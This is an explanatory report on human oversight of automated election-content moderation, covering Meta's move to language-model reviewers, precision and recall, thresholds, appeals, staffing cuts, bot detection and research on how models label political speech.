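# Human oversight of automated enforcement on election content

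## What automated election enforcement is and what overseeing it means

Social media companies set rules for what people may post, advertise and do around an election, and enforce them largely with software. Enforcement is automated when software decides to act on a post, an ad, an account or a chatbot request without a person approving that case. Companies automate mainly because of volume. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight large platforms reported over the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election. Those actions covered every kind of content, but the same systems handle election posts. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) studied 439 million decisions from the same public database and found that platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Meta has since moved further towards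 AI review.

Human oversight is whatever allows people to check, correct or stop automated enforcement decisions. It can involve several distinct jobs, which are easier to tell apart once you know what the rules cover and how a single decision is made.

### What the rules cover and how companies respond

The most specific election rules concern false voting information. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes false claims about the dates, places, times and methods of voting, about who may vote, and about whether a candidate is running. Impersonation is a separate offence. A 2024 version of X's *Civic integrity policy* bars fake accounts that claim to belong to a candidate, a party or an electoral authority, and it also covers the intimidation of voters and election workers. Other rules cover networks of fake accounts run by one operator. These networks break the rules by how the accounts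 behave, and each post may look harmless on its own. Meta reports that it has removed more than 200 such networks since 2017. Political ads have their own rules. Meta requires advertisers to pass an authorisation process, and it may remove some election content in particular regions ahead of voting.

Removal is the most familiar response to a violation. A company can also leave an item up but reduce its reach, as TikTok does when it makes a video ineligible for the For You feed, its main page of recommendations. It can attach a label, which Meta may do to realistic, digitally altered video or audio that could seriously mislead the public. Meta may reject the same material if it is submitted as an ad. A company can also temporarily restrict an account's features or suspend the account entirely.

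The equivalent for chatbots is refusing to answer. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies*, which a group of 24 US civil-society organisations published in June 2026, asked developers to have chatbots send users to official election pages instead of answering questions about when, where and how to vote.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a volunteer in the fictional Alder County posts on the evening before an election, "Polls here close at 7 tomorrow, not 8. Go early." Polls close at 8 everywhere else in the state, but the county's election office shortened its hours that afternoon, so the post is true. However, giving a false closing time is an obvious way to keep people from voting, and someone doing that could post the same words.

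By the time the volunteer presses "post", people have already made several important decisions. According to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, a company sets its content standards, writes detailed guidelines for moderators, and trains both moderators and classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule. Staff also choose the thresholds, the scores above which the system acts or sends a case to a person.

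After a user uploads a post, software can compare it with a bank of material the company has already banned and act automatically on copies. This is called hash matching, and companies often extend it to near-copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example of how this fails. A person can easily tell that a screenshot of a false headline is the same item even with a computer's menu bar along the top, and that the headline is different if someone changes two words and makes it true. Both are hard for software to get right. If a moderator had added a false "polls close at 7" graphic from a neighbouring county to the bank, a true graphic from Alder County could match it.

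If nothing matches, a classifier scores the post. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses that score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Suppose the company deleted posts scoring above 0.95 and sent those between 0.60 and 0.95 to reviewers. If the volunteer's post scored 0.97, it would be deleted before anyone at the company had read it, but at 0.85 it would join a review queue. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described the same division, with software allowed to remove near-certain violations while people reviewed less certain ones.

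The rules that determine which cases in the queue a person sees, and when, are called routing. Meta ranks cases by severity, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A post with forty shares in one county may rank low. If it stays visible while it waits and no reviewer reaches it before the polls close, the result is the same as a decision to leave it up.

A reviewer who does open the post has to find out when polls close in Alder County. According to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, the company's moderators judge whether a claim is accurate, false or unverifiable. They consult a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined and send new ones to outside fact-checking organisations. A change of hours made that same afternoon will not be in any database, so a reviewer can look at the state's website, see 8 p.m., and remove the post, making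 the same mistake as the classifier for the same reason.

The volunteer now gets a notice and can appeal. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, the post stays hidden while a new reviewer looks at it. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If not, it goes to another reviewer, whose decision is final. Restoring a post therefore takes one more step than keeping it down, which matters when only hours are left. A person may not review the appeal at all, because Meta uses a mix of people and technology and acknowledges that in busy periods it may not get to every appeal. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok penalised a video by the British fact-checking charity and rejected its appeal. The charity could not tell whether any moderator had watched the video. TikTok reinstated it and called the penalty a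 moderation error only after Full Fact had published its complaint.

Some users can take a dispute further, to a body outside the company. In the EU, they can use an independent settlement body such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2025). Meta's users can also ask the Oversight Board for a ruling, and its decisions on individual posts bind the company.

The Oversight Board's *Australian Electoral Commission Voting Rules* (2024) concerned two Facebook users who, days before Australia's October 2023 referendum, shared a screenshot of the electoral commission explaining how it counts double votes. One added the caption "vote early, vote often, and vote NO". Meta's software, which was searching for phrases including "double vote", found that phrase in the text of the image and queued both posts for human reviewers, who removed them. Each user received a strike and a 30-day limit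 on features such as posting in groups. Both appealed, and the Board upheld the removals. By the definition above, this was not automated enforcement, because people decided whether to remove the posts that the software found. Two correct removals are also little evidence of how many harmless posts the same keywords picked out, and the Board encouraged Meta to develop measures of how well the keyword system works.

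### Wrongful actions and missed violations

The Alder County removal is a wrongful action, or false positive: enforcement against something that broke no rule. Had the county kept its usual hours and the post stayed up, it would have been a missed violation, or false negative. Two measures summarise how often a system makes each mistake. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Recall is the share of all violations that the system acted on. Take an invented batch of 100,000 posts about voting, of which 200 break a rule:

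| | Broke a rule | Broke no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acted | 120 | 40 (wrongful actions) | 160 |
| System left alone | 80 (missed violations) | 99,760 | 99,840 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision here is 120 out of 160, or 75%, so one action in four hit a post that broke no rule. Recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the system missed two violations in five. Yet it was right about 99,880 of the 100,000 posts, and a company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.88%, even though software that never acted would be 99.8% accurate.

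The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes interpreting it as precision and recall, partly because each relates to a different right. A platform with low precision is interfering with lawful expression, while one with low recall is failing to protect people from illegal content. A single blended score would hide which of these was happening.

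Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. If staff raise the deletion threshold from 0.95 to 0.99, the system keeps up some of the 40 innocent posts but also misses more violations. No setting is technically correct, so whoever picks the threshold is judging which mistake is worse.

A company's ordinary records do not supply all the figures in the table, either. The company knows that it acted 160 times, but someone has to judge which 40 of those actions were wrong, and the 80 missed violations are unmarked among 99,840 other posts. Appeals are a poor substitute for this review. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many people whose posts a platform wrongly blocks never appeal, and that some groups are more willing to appeal than others. Meta itself warns against reading its appeal totals as a sign of accuracy.

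All of these counts also depend on the rule in force at the time. According to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, YouTube tightened its policy on election fraud claims in December 2020 and began removing new videos that broke it, then in June 2023 began allowing claims that the 2020 US election was stolen. A video making that claim was a missed violation if it was left up in 2022, but removing it under the old rule in 2024 would have been a wrongful action.

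### Where people can oversee the process

One option is for a person to approve each case before the platform acts, as Meta's reviewers did in Australia. This would have stopped the deletion at 0.97 if the reviewer had known about the county's new hours. But approval is slow, and a false post may keep circulating while it waits. Reviewers who see hundreds of mostly correct suggestions may also start accepting them without much checking, which researchers call automation bias. Approval also covers only what software has flagged, so none of the 80 missed violations in the table would reach a reviewer.

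People can instead watch the system as it runs, with the power to stop it. They follow the volume of removals and complaints, and can switch off a rule, raise a threshold or delete an entry from the bank. This suits correlated errors, which occur together because many decisions come from the same model, rule or bank. If the "polls close at 7" graphic is in the bank, every volunteer in Alder County loses the same post within the hour, and one employee can help all of them by deleting the entry. The Oversight Board recounts that Meta set up a virtual operations centre for the final week of the Australian campaign, with extra teams to respond to urgent cases. Responding to urgent cases is a narrower job than this kind of oversight, which also requires the power to halt the software.

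In an audit, staff or outsiders re-judge a random sample of past decisions, called an audit sample. The sample can include posts that the system left alone, so auditors can find violations that nobody flagged as well as removals that nobody contested. An audit will rarely restore the volunteer's post in time, but staff can use the results of a September audit to correct a threshold before a November election.

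Appeals can restore a particular post but reveal little about the system as a whole. They depend on someone noticing the action, which is harder when a post has only lost reach, and then complaining about it. Meta also accepts appeals from people who reported a post that it then left up, so appeals can address missed violations too.

The people who write the rules and set the thresholds settle far more cases than any reviewer does, but they are easily overlooked. In the Australian case, Meta's internal guidelines defined "illegal voting" with examples such as voting twice or stealing ballots, while the public rule contained no definition. The Oversight Board found the public rule insufficiently clear and recommended that Meta publish its definition. Overseeing the people who set rules and thresholds means asking for their reasons as well as their error rates.

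Calls for human oversight do not always specify which of these jobs they mean. In Verified Voting's letter, organisations asked platforms to "maintain human oversight over AI moderation" but did not say what form it should take. A company could claim to comply by having staff approve every removal in advance, or by employing a few people to read appeals.

### Why elections are a hard case

Many moderation mistakes do little lasting damage if a company fixes them within a week, but a mistake about election content must be fixed before polls close if the correction is to affect the vote. The Oversight Board published its Australian decision in May 2024, almost seven months after the referendum and too late to affect anyone's vote. This deadline is why the 24 organisations asked platforms to step up their measures from 90 days before the US general election until officials certify the results.

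Restoring a post later also does not undo the harm. If the volunteer's post comes back on Wednesday, the neighbour who arrived at 7:30 on Tuesday has still missed the vote. Removing a false post on Wednesday is likewise too late for anyone who missed the vote because of it. People can lose their vote under either a cautious or an aggressive threshold, so neither is a safe default.

The facts may be disputed or new. Meta says it has no general ban on misinformation because what is true one minute may not be true the next, and because it lacks perfect access to information. Voting hours are among the easiest political facts to check, yet the Alder County post still went wrong. Meaning is harder to judge. The second Australian user had written "smash the voting centres". Meta thought a literal reading would make this a threat of violence, most of the Board read it as a call to flood the polls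 with repeat votes, and a minority found it too ambiguous to justify removal.

Activity also surges as voting approaches, and a real mobilisation can look like an attack. In October 2026, Meta's security software mistook activity from an anti-Trump coalition's Instagram account for bot traffic and suspended the account during an early-voting drive, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. These surges also fill review queues, so appeals may slow down when they are most urgent.

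Finally, a platform has to treat rivals alike. Dagens PS's *Meta pressas efter avstängt konto inför valet*, a Swedish report that draws on the US site Ars Technica, notes that Meta had recently acknowledged wrongly shutting down a Republican Facebook account as well. A single error on one or both sides is too little evidence to show either bias or equal treatment. A proper test would compare precision and recall between political camps, because a neutral rule can still produce more errors on one camp's slogans or posting habits. That comparison would require sorting accounts by their politics, and many users would object to a platform doing so.

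## How much enforcement companies have handed to software

For years Meta used both software to look for spam and abuse and human reviewers, many of them working for contractors such as Accenture, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In 2025 Meta cut back what its software removed because too many removals were mistakes. In 2026 it began giving software much of its reviewers' work.

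### Fewer removals in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been wrong, excluding those against large spam attacks. Meta reviewed its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the thresholds of others. It kept searching for illegal and high-severity violations but relied more on users to report less severe ones first. Meta (2026) has since listed terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as examples of severe content, but not false voting information.

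Meta said it had halved its US enforcement mistakes by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. This doesn't prove that the software became better at telling good posts from bad ones because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. If a company used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 500 with the same precision, it has halved its mistakes to 75 without improving its judgement. Meta reported acting on less content across a range of policy areas. The worldwide precision figures it published later that year, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, suggest some real improvement, though probably a smaller one than 75%.

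Removing less content risks missing more violations. Meta tracks this through prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules, and most of its estimates barely changed in early 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

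The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, found a much larger change, with hateful comments on Facebook quadrupling since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers tripled. These findings are compatible with Meta's, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could triple without noticeably changing an average over everything people see. But a before-and-after count can't establish that weaker enforcement caused the rise, because a new US administration also took office that January and people may have posted more abuse.

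Meanwhile, Meta was testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as moderators. It trained them on its Community Standards to judge whether a post breaks a rule. Older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes, and Meta hoped language models would do better. By May 2025 it reported that they had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas". It was also letting them take posts out of review queues when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but it also means a post can stay up without anyone reviewing it. If a model wrongly clears a false claim about polling hours, no reviewer will see it unless something else returns it to the queue.

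### Replacing reviewers in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". It also said that it compares a model's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the model make real decisions.

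People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, monitor performance, and make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions". Meta's two examples of such decisions were final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Neither would help the volunteer in Alder County, who lost a post, not an account. The promise that people will decide complex cases might help, but only if something first identifies the post as complex, and a classifier would treat a closing time that looks wrong as an easy case.

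Meta named no election category in either document. It gave results only for fraud and scams, adult content and impersonation. Impersonation is the closest to an election rule, and Meta said its AI had cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. County clerks and first-time candidates are much less famous, so a model may have far less material to learn from when spotting fakes of them. Meta gave no results for false voting dates, voter eligibility or voter intimidation, and it did not say whether or when AI would take over from reviewers on those topics.

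The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) describes a June 2026 Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the plans, that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. Meta hoped to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The plan covered ads as well as posts, as MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) notes, and could save billions of dollars a year. Meta said it aimed to make better use of the technology, not to save money.

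The half refers to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not to half of all enforcement, most of which software already handled. The 90% refers to review requests for certain kinds of content, which accounts of the report do not name, so the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, goes further than the reporting supports. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* contains an unrelated 90% figure, from internal documents under which Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Those assessments take place before launch and do not decide what happens to individual posts.

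Meta may have met its own condition for every category it has handed over, but outsiders can't check because they haven't seen the tests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that some staff thought the company was moving too quickly and said the models had blocked or hidden harmless content. It also reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta should restart its testing after a switch like this, because a good result for one model is weak evidence of how another will handle the same posts.

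### What Meta's accuracy figures leave open

Meta made its first accuracy claim for the new systems in March, saying that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By June the company was giving lower figures for a broader range of content, saying that its language models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more actual violations. If this average included adult solicitation, mistakes in other areas must have fallen by less than 13% on average, and may have risen in some.

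Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the later figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified. It adds that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Any of this missing information could change what the figures mean.

Take the definition of a mistake. It might cover only wrongful removals, or it might cover missed violations as well. Suppose that in an invented test with 200 violations, human reviewers catch 180, miss 20, and wrongly remove 20 innocent posts. An AI system then catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes of both kinds combined:

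| | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 180 | 198 |
| Missed violations | 20 | 2 |
| Wrongful removals | 20 | 33 |
| All mistakes | 40 | 35 |

Both of Meta's claims would be true of this system, but it removes 33 innocent posts where people removed 20. Precision falls from 90% to about 86%. If Meta counted only wrongful removals as mistakes, the same 13% would mean the system removed fewer innocent posts. Without Meta's definition of a mistake, readers can't tell whether the new system is safer for lawful speech.

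The average can also hide a higher error rate on election posts, because they are a small part of what Meta moderates. Suppose they make up 1% of the test cases and human reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every category. An AI system could get 20% of the election posts wrong and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall if its error rate on everything else was about 8.6%.

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. These figures don't measure how often the systems are right in each language. A useful test would report precision and recall for each language and policy area, and would include posts written during an election campaign.

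Meta also plans to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Such estimates depend heavily on who labels the sample. For example, the same document attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how Meta trained its human reviewers. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations in both tasks, and the published prevalence would be too low.

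The co-chairs of the Oversight Board responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits based on actual performance. They thought the plan could bring significant benefits if it met Meta's goals.

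### Why companies automate

Some of those benefits do not depend on Meta's percentages. The simplest is that software can handle the volume. If a reviewer can judge 500 posts a day, checking two million removals a day would take 4,000 reviewers, and that excludes any review of posts the software left alone. A platform the size of Facebook could not have a person approve every action without hiring a huge number of reviewers or acting on far fewer posts.

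Speed is another advantage, since a review that comes after the polls close is too late to affect the vote. Software can act within seconds and work as fast on election night as on a quiet day. It could also help voters who use languages for which a company employs few or no reviewers. Aswad and her fellow co-chairs list better moderation in such languages among the possible gains.

Automation may also make decisions more consistent. Two tired reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same caption, which is a particular problem when rival parties have posted it. However, a consistent model also repeats the same error across similar posts, and an ordinary software fault can cause many errors at once. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Its summary did not give the dates or the number of posts affected.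 A few days of doubled errors would barely change a quarterly average, but they could span an entire early-voting drive.

Finally, automation can protect reviewers. Former moderators whom Meta hired through outside firms in Kenya have taken legal action over their work. They described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after watching graphic and violent material for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of an investigation by The Guardian. Sparing people this work is a strong reason to automate the review of graphic violence, but a much weaker reason to automate decisions about polling hours or campaign slogans, which rarely traumatise reviewers and more often require local knowledge.

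### How many people are left

On 18 August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, and eighteen other members of Congress sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter asking about Meta's election staff before the US midterms. Jackson (2026), in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, reports that the letter's nine questions covered subjects including staffing plans and the budget for election integrity teams. The letter also raised concerns about Meta's retreat from fact-checking, its automation of risk reviews, and AI-generated content, including deepfakes of Senate candidates in Texas and Georgia. Mullin gave Meta until 18 September to reply, less than seven weeks before election day. Meta did not respond to a request for comment from KQED, the broadcaster that published the story.

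Error rates measure how well a system performs on the cases in a test, but a company also needs people who can notice and fix unexpected failures. Those people need to know how the system works and have the authority to change it.

On 25 November, after the election, The Guardian published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams" and said that some moderation teams had lost half or even two thirds of their staff. Several times recently, this employee had tried to raise a problem with a team and found that it no longer existed. The cuts affected both low-paid contractors and the full-time employees who handled more complicated cases.

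The employees said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove content that should stay up. They argued that each failure reaches more users because the software works so much faster than people. They also said it had become harder to get a wrongful removal reversed, even for users who know someone at the company. Constantin (2026) had similarly reported, in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that users who had wrongly lost accounts often found that their only route of appeal led to more AI. Meta promised in March that people would make the *final* decision on such appeals, which leaves room for software to handle the earlier stages.

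Even Meta's employees found its systems opaque. They described a mix of language models and older algorithms, with thousands of constantly changing factors that affect how the company classifies and displays content. This makes oversight harder in practice, because an employee can't switch off the faulty part of a system without knowing which part it is. One employee thought the opacity also gave Meta "plausible deniability" over contentious political decisions. The employees could not rule out political influence on the algorithms' design, but their suspicion is not evidence of it.

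Meta said allegations of political bias in its enforcement were unfounded and that the same rules apply to everyone. It repeated its figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations caught, and said users can appeal. The statement, as Știrile ProTV printed it, contained no staffing numbers.

The two sides are mostly describing different things. A model could beat the average reviewer in a test while the company became worse at correcting the mistakes that remained. The employees are well placed to know that a team has disappeared, but an error rate can't be calculated from their examples. Meta has the data to calculate one but has published only two averages. The staff accounts are the more specific evidence on the speed of appeals and the number of people handling them, though they are anonymous and limited to what a few people saw.

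Outside counts do not show how much enforcement is automated either. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, has recorded a sharp rise in incidents. Some reports, including *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), give 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae's more detailed breakdown has 657 incidents across all platforms, with 514 on Meta's, which is still well over twice the 2025 total in half the time. But the group can only record cases it hears about, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. The records also do not show that every action was wrong or that AI was responsible. Of 296 cases in which the user was known to have appealed, only 98 had a documented response, and it is unclear whether people wrote those responses.

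### TikTok, YouTube and X

The EU's public database of moderation decisions shows that many companies besides Meta rely on software. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms, including TikTok, YouTube and X, to publish regular reports on their use of automation, its possible error rate, and how many reviewers they have for each official EU language.

These disclosures give outsiders more information than Meta's two averages, but they are a poor basis for ranking platforms. A platform that deletes a lot of spam will report a high automated share even if people review every political post. One that removes little may report a lower share because it has left violations up. Error rates are also hard to compare, because one company could re-judge a random sample of its decisions while another counted only successful appeals.

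The language figures are the most useful for elections. A company with thousands of English-speaking reviewers may have very few who can read Slovak or Maltese, and those few would have to catch the software's mistakes in a national campaign. Even these headcounts can mislead, because a reviewer who reads three languages may be counted three times, and a general moderator may not know the country's voting rules. To judge whether a platform is ready for a particular election, an outsider would need to know how many qualified reviewers are on duty in the relevant language during the final week, and how many cases the software is likely to send them.

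## How an automated decision is made and where it goes wrong

Platforms mainly use five kinds of software to enforce their rules on election content: keyword filters, hash matching, classifiers, large language models that apply a written policy, and systems that look for bots by analyzing how accounts behave. A single post may pass through several of them. They fail in different ways, and the number of reviewers a platform needs in the final week of a campaign depends partly on what its software gets wrong.

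### Keyword filters and hash matching

A keyword filter compares the text of a post with a list that staff have written and reports a match or no match. In the Australian referendum case, Meta's software found the phrase "double vote" in the text of an image. A filter like that would also match "Nobody can double vote, so stop worrying", and it would miss "v0te tw1ce". According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the AfriHate project, which collected hate-speech data in fifteen African languages, noted both failures in the Global South. Platforms left some abuse unmoderated and censored people because a keyword appeared out of context.

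Hash matching converts an image or video into a string of data (the hash) and looks for a match in a bank of stored hashes. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how this works at Meta. Each bank serves one policy or a section of it, and staff choose what happens after a match. The software can delete the item, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because reviewers have already cleared it. Staff can also set a bank to check only new uploads or to search everything already on the platform, so adding a new entry can lead to the removal of a post more than a year old.

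A bank can match only content that someone has added to it. In its comment on the Colombian case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US non-profit, distinguished finding copies of known items from detecting new ones. A bank will therefore miss a newly made false graphic. Meta explains in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it fills some banks before high-risk periods such as elections. This helps it act quickly, but a lawful graphic added by mistake may already be in the bank when campaigning peaks.

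### Classifiers and written policies

A classifier learns from a large number of posts that people have labeled as violating or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit those labels. It can then score new posts, usually between 0 and 1. It tends to repeat mistakes in the labels, and it does worst on posts unlike the ones in its training data.

Labels are often poor outside the major languages. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post on the Deeplinks blog of the US digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites a 2025 report on labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The report found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who speak the languages. According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which the post also cites, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content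 wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure is several years old, so it is weak evidence about Meta's current systems.

A large language model can apply a written policy directly. It takes the policy and a post as input and outputs a label, often with an explanation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, 2026) describes one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can use with any policy they write. Rules are easier to change with this kind of model because staff only have to edit a paragraph, while a classifier would need new labels and retraining. If staff learned of Alder County's shorter hours, they could add them to the policy that same afternoon.

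The edit might not work, however. Neumann argues that rules in a prompt can't fully govern what a model does. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) supports this with an audit of how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, which are words that the group they once insulted now uses with pride. None of the systems' decisions reliably matched the communities' own judgement, and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A company that rewrites its policy could therefore get much better explanations while still removing the same posts. The only way to know whether an edit worked is to run the model again on posts where the right answer is known and count the decisions that changed.

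### Bot detection

Bot detection assesses accounts by their behaviour. The inputs can include an account's age, when and how often it posts, whom it follows, and whether other accounts do the same things at the same time. The output is a score for one account or a cluster of accounts that appear to have one operator.

Real campaigners can produce the same pattern. Hundreds of volunteers may join in the same week, follow the same candidate and share the same graphic at the hour the campaign suggested. Meta's suspension of the anti-Trump coalition's account in October 2026 was a mistake of this kind. But an operator can avoid detection by spacing out the posts and having a language model write each one differently. Public research data may not show how well detectors catch such posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) credits open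 collections of Twitter accounts that include one from 2017 and one from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

### How language models handle political speech

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few large tests of how language models label election posts. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta checked nearly 100,000 X posts that mentioned the 2024 election for conspiracy, speculation, sensationalism, hate speech and satire. Three crowd workers also labelled each of a random 1,000 posts, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. The study then combined the models into groups of three that decided by majority vote. On average, these groups found 85% of the posts that people had labelled as speculation and 81% of those labelled as conspiracy, but only 64% of the hate speech, 62% of the sensationalism and 49% of the satire.

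Satire breaks no rule, but a system that doesn't recognise a joke will treat it as a sincere claim or insult, and may remove it under the rule against false claims or the rule against bullying. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting misinformation, explains that satire and misinformation are hard to tell apart because both use heightened emotion, villains and claims that nobody can disprove, and a system that processes only the text can't determine what the writer meant.

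People also struggled with satire. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of crowd workers averaged 0.16 for satire, compared with 0.43 for conspiracy. Pairs of models were much more consistent on satire, averaging 0.53, but that doesn't mean they were right. Agreement between the models' majority vote and the crowd workers' was only 0.23.

The test has other limits. Only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, and workers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech, so a different group might have chosen different "correct" answers. The workers also didn't check facts. A model that is good at spotting speculation may still accept a false poll closing time, which reads like an ordinary public notice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

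The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* concerns an August 2024 Facebook post that put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz onto the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two characters pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" and restored it after the Board took up the user's appeal. The Board published its decision two weeks before the election, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta’s handling of a satirical image*. The Board called the picture commonplace satire and said the mistake raised serious concerns about Meta's ability to judge election content.

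Neither side has said whether software or a person removed the picture. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) says only that the removal happened "upon initial review". It is therefore hard to know what Meta should fix, because a reviewer's mistake may call for better training, while a classifier's mistake may have removed many similar pictures. Meta restored the post because it does not count pinching someone through clothing as sexual activity, so the system may have recognised the joke but misapplied the rule on sexualised images.

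Models can also flag political talk that contains nothing offensive. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models online comments that people had judged harmless and asked whether each comment was toxic. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are," and roughly half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. Larger models generally made fewer mistakes.

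To find out what the models associated with such comments, the researchers asked three of them to describe who would write each one and in what situation. The descriptions leaned more towards debate, conspiracy and politics for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than the two weaker models, but its mistakes were more strongly tied to particular topics. In all three models, the descriptions also leaned more towards Republicans than Democrats, but this does not show that the models flagged more Republican comments. The models are now old, and the study tested toxicity rather than election rules. It still gives a reason to check political posts separately, because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall may concentrate them in those posts.

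Performance also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites research showing that developers train multilingual models on far more English than any other language, and that the models work substantially better in English. In the AfriHate tests, results depended heavily on the African language tested. Many voters also mix languages in a sentence or write one language in another's script. Hindi speakers, for example, often use the Latin alphabet. Most safety tests contain no such text, so a company can report good results for both Hindi and English without knowing how its system handles text that mixes them.

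### Choosing the threshold

Once a detector has produced a score, the company needs a rule for acting on it. Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, c_FP the cost of a wrongful action and c_FN the cost of a missed violation. If the company acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is better when

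(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

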